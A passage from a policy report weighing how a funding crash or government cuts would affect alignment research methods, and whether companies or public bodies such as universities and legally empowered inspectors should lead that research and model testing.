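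A crash might also make computing cheaper and leave experienced engineers looking for work, which would help any funder that still had money. A crash is the hardest scenario to predict because the closest precedent, the collapse of FTX, happened while the rest of the field was growing.

Government cuts would do the least immediate damage to most of the seven methods, because companies and philanthropists could keep paying for them. Debate is again an exception, since much of its recent theory came from the UK institute. University interpretability groups could also lose shared computing. Some cuts are likely in the United States, where the White House's senior science adviser has said that overall federal research funding will fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The $5 billion is for using AI in science, not for making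 AI safe.

Government cuts would do more damage later than immediately, because public grants made for other purposes have often led to alignment methods. It is therefore much easier to predict that existing methods would survive the cuts than to estimate how many future ones would be lost.

### Should companies remain central?

The main argument for keeping companies at the center is that alignment training has to happen where developers train the models. A university can show that a training method works on an open-weight model, but only a company can apply it to its own next product and stop the release if the method fails. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra. Company researchers also see failures first, often months before outsiders can use the model. If governments and foundations took over the research, companies might have fewer people who understood it well enough to use it.

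Public bodies also have a good case, particularly on cost. One hundred university groups of five people would spend $264 million a year on AI if they all used it at OpenAI's October rate. That is about 3% of NSF's 2026 budget, though salaries and hardware would add a lot. Public researchers can also study harms that don't affect a company's customers, publish results that embarrass a company, and keep working on a method such as debate that may never make money.

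Public bodies could therefore take over most of the research on the seven methods if governments were willing to pay for it. But they couldn't apply the methods to the strongest models unless a government trained such models itself, which would cost far more than any alignment program described here.

Testing those models is different, because governments could gain the access they need by law. Сизов reported that Anthropic compares METR's position with that of the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. But those examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR depends on an invitation. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A company that had lost interest in alignment would have little reason to keep that pledge, but a public inspector with legal powers could still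 get in.
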